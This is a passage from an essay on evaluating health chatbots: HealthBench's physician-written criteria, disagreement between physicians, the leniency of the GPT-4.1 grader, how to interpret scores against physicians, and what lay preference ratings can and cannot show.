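The main alternative is to have experts decide what a good answer must contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this for 5,000 realistic health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, and that it has 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. An LLM, GPT-4.1, checks whether each answer meets the criteria. A criterion can require an answer to ask about a missing fact or send the patient to an emergency department, so a pleasant answer that omits a required step will lose marks.

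Expert review takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers. If each review took five minutes, which is only a guess, the total would be about 58,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person.

Physicians also disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and only 2.4% of the variation came from some being stricter than others. They disagreed most often about whether an answer sought enough context (30%), followed by emergency referrals (26%). Failing to ask for important facts was also the most common fault in the answers that Draelos and colleagues collected, so physicians' verdicts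 seem least consistent on something especially important for safety.

Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question was uncertain. Fuller descriptions of the patient might help, but they would also make the test less realistic, because patients leave things out.

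The automated grader introduces errors of its own. It agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, but it tends to be lenient. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI benchmarks, gives counts for cases with two clinicians. When both judged that an answer met a criterion, GPT-4.1 passed it in 3,175 of 3,396 cases (93%). When both judged that it did not, GPT-4.1 passed it in 246 of 451 cases (55%). These rates give a d-prime of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.8. The grader can therefore tell good answers from bad ones but, like many lay readers, accepts too many bad ones. Graders can also favour longer answers, so HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

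Agreement between doctors and a grader doesn't prove that either is right. *Position* points out that the same counts could occur whether GPT-4.1 is right 66% of the time or always. It also objects more broadly that these benchmarks rest on clinicians' opinions rather than patient outcomes.

A high score on HealthBench Professional is also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. About a third of the test consists of conversations in which doctors were trying to expose weaknesses, and the test deliberately overrepresents hard cases. The score doesn't measure the share of ordinary answers that are safe, and a chatbot that outscores physicians on written replies might not do better with a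 patient in the room. *MDIA* (2026) adds that a company has a possible conflict of interest when it both sells models and writes the test.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians. Experts are much better than lay people at noticing a missed warning sign, but this is still a preference test and needs the same precautions to keep style from influencing the ratings. OpenAI also says that the share of health answers with a suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether it fell, for example, from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

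### What lay ratings are good for

Physicians' criteria can't entirely replace lay readers' opinions. A physician can predict whether a patient will find an answer clear, but the patient is the better judge. This matters because even an accurate answer won't help many people if they don't understand it or want to use it. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), Australians compared an AI's summary of a consultation with a clinician's, and their preferences reflected relevance, completeness and ease of use. These are sensible reasons to prefer a document that people have to read and act on.

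Lay ratings directly measure how clear an answer seems, how satisfied people are and whether they would use the system again. People can find an answer clear and still misunderstand it, so to measure understanding, researchers have to ask them what the answer told them to do.

Clarity can also conflict with accuracy. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. A developer who selected answers only for readability might have discarded some of the best medical advice. But if physicians had first removed the inaccurate and unsafe answers, lay people could have chosen among the rest without that risk. When two answers are equally accurate, their accuracy terms cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula, so people's choices measure only the qualities they can judge.

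Lay preferences can therefore show which of several medically sound answers people find clearest, which tone they like and whether they would come back. They can't show that an answer is accurate, that it includes the necessary warnings or that a new model is safer than the last one. Bean and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that preferences also can't show that a chatbot helped. Answering those questions requires physicians to check the answers and experiments to measure what people do after reading them.
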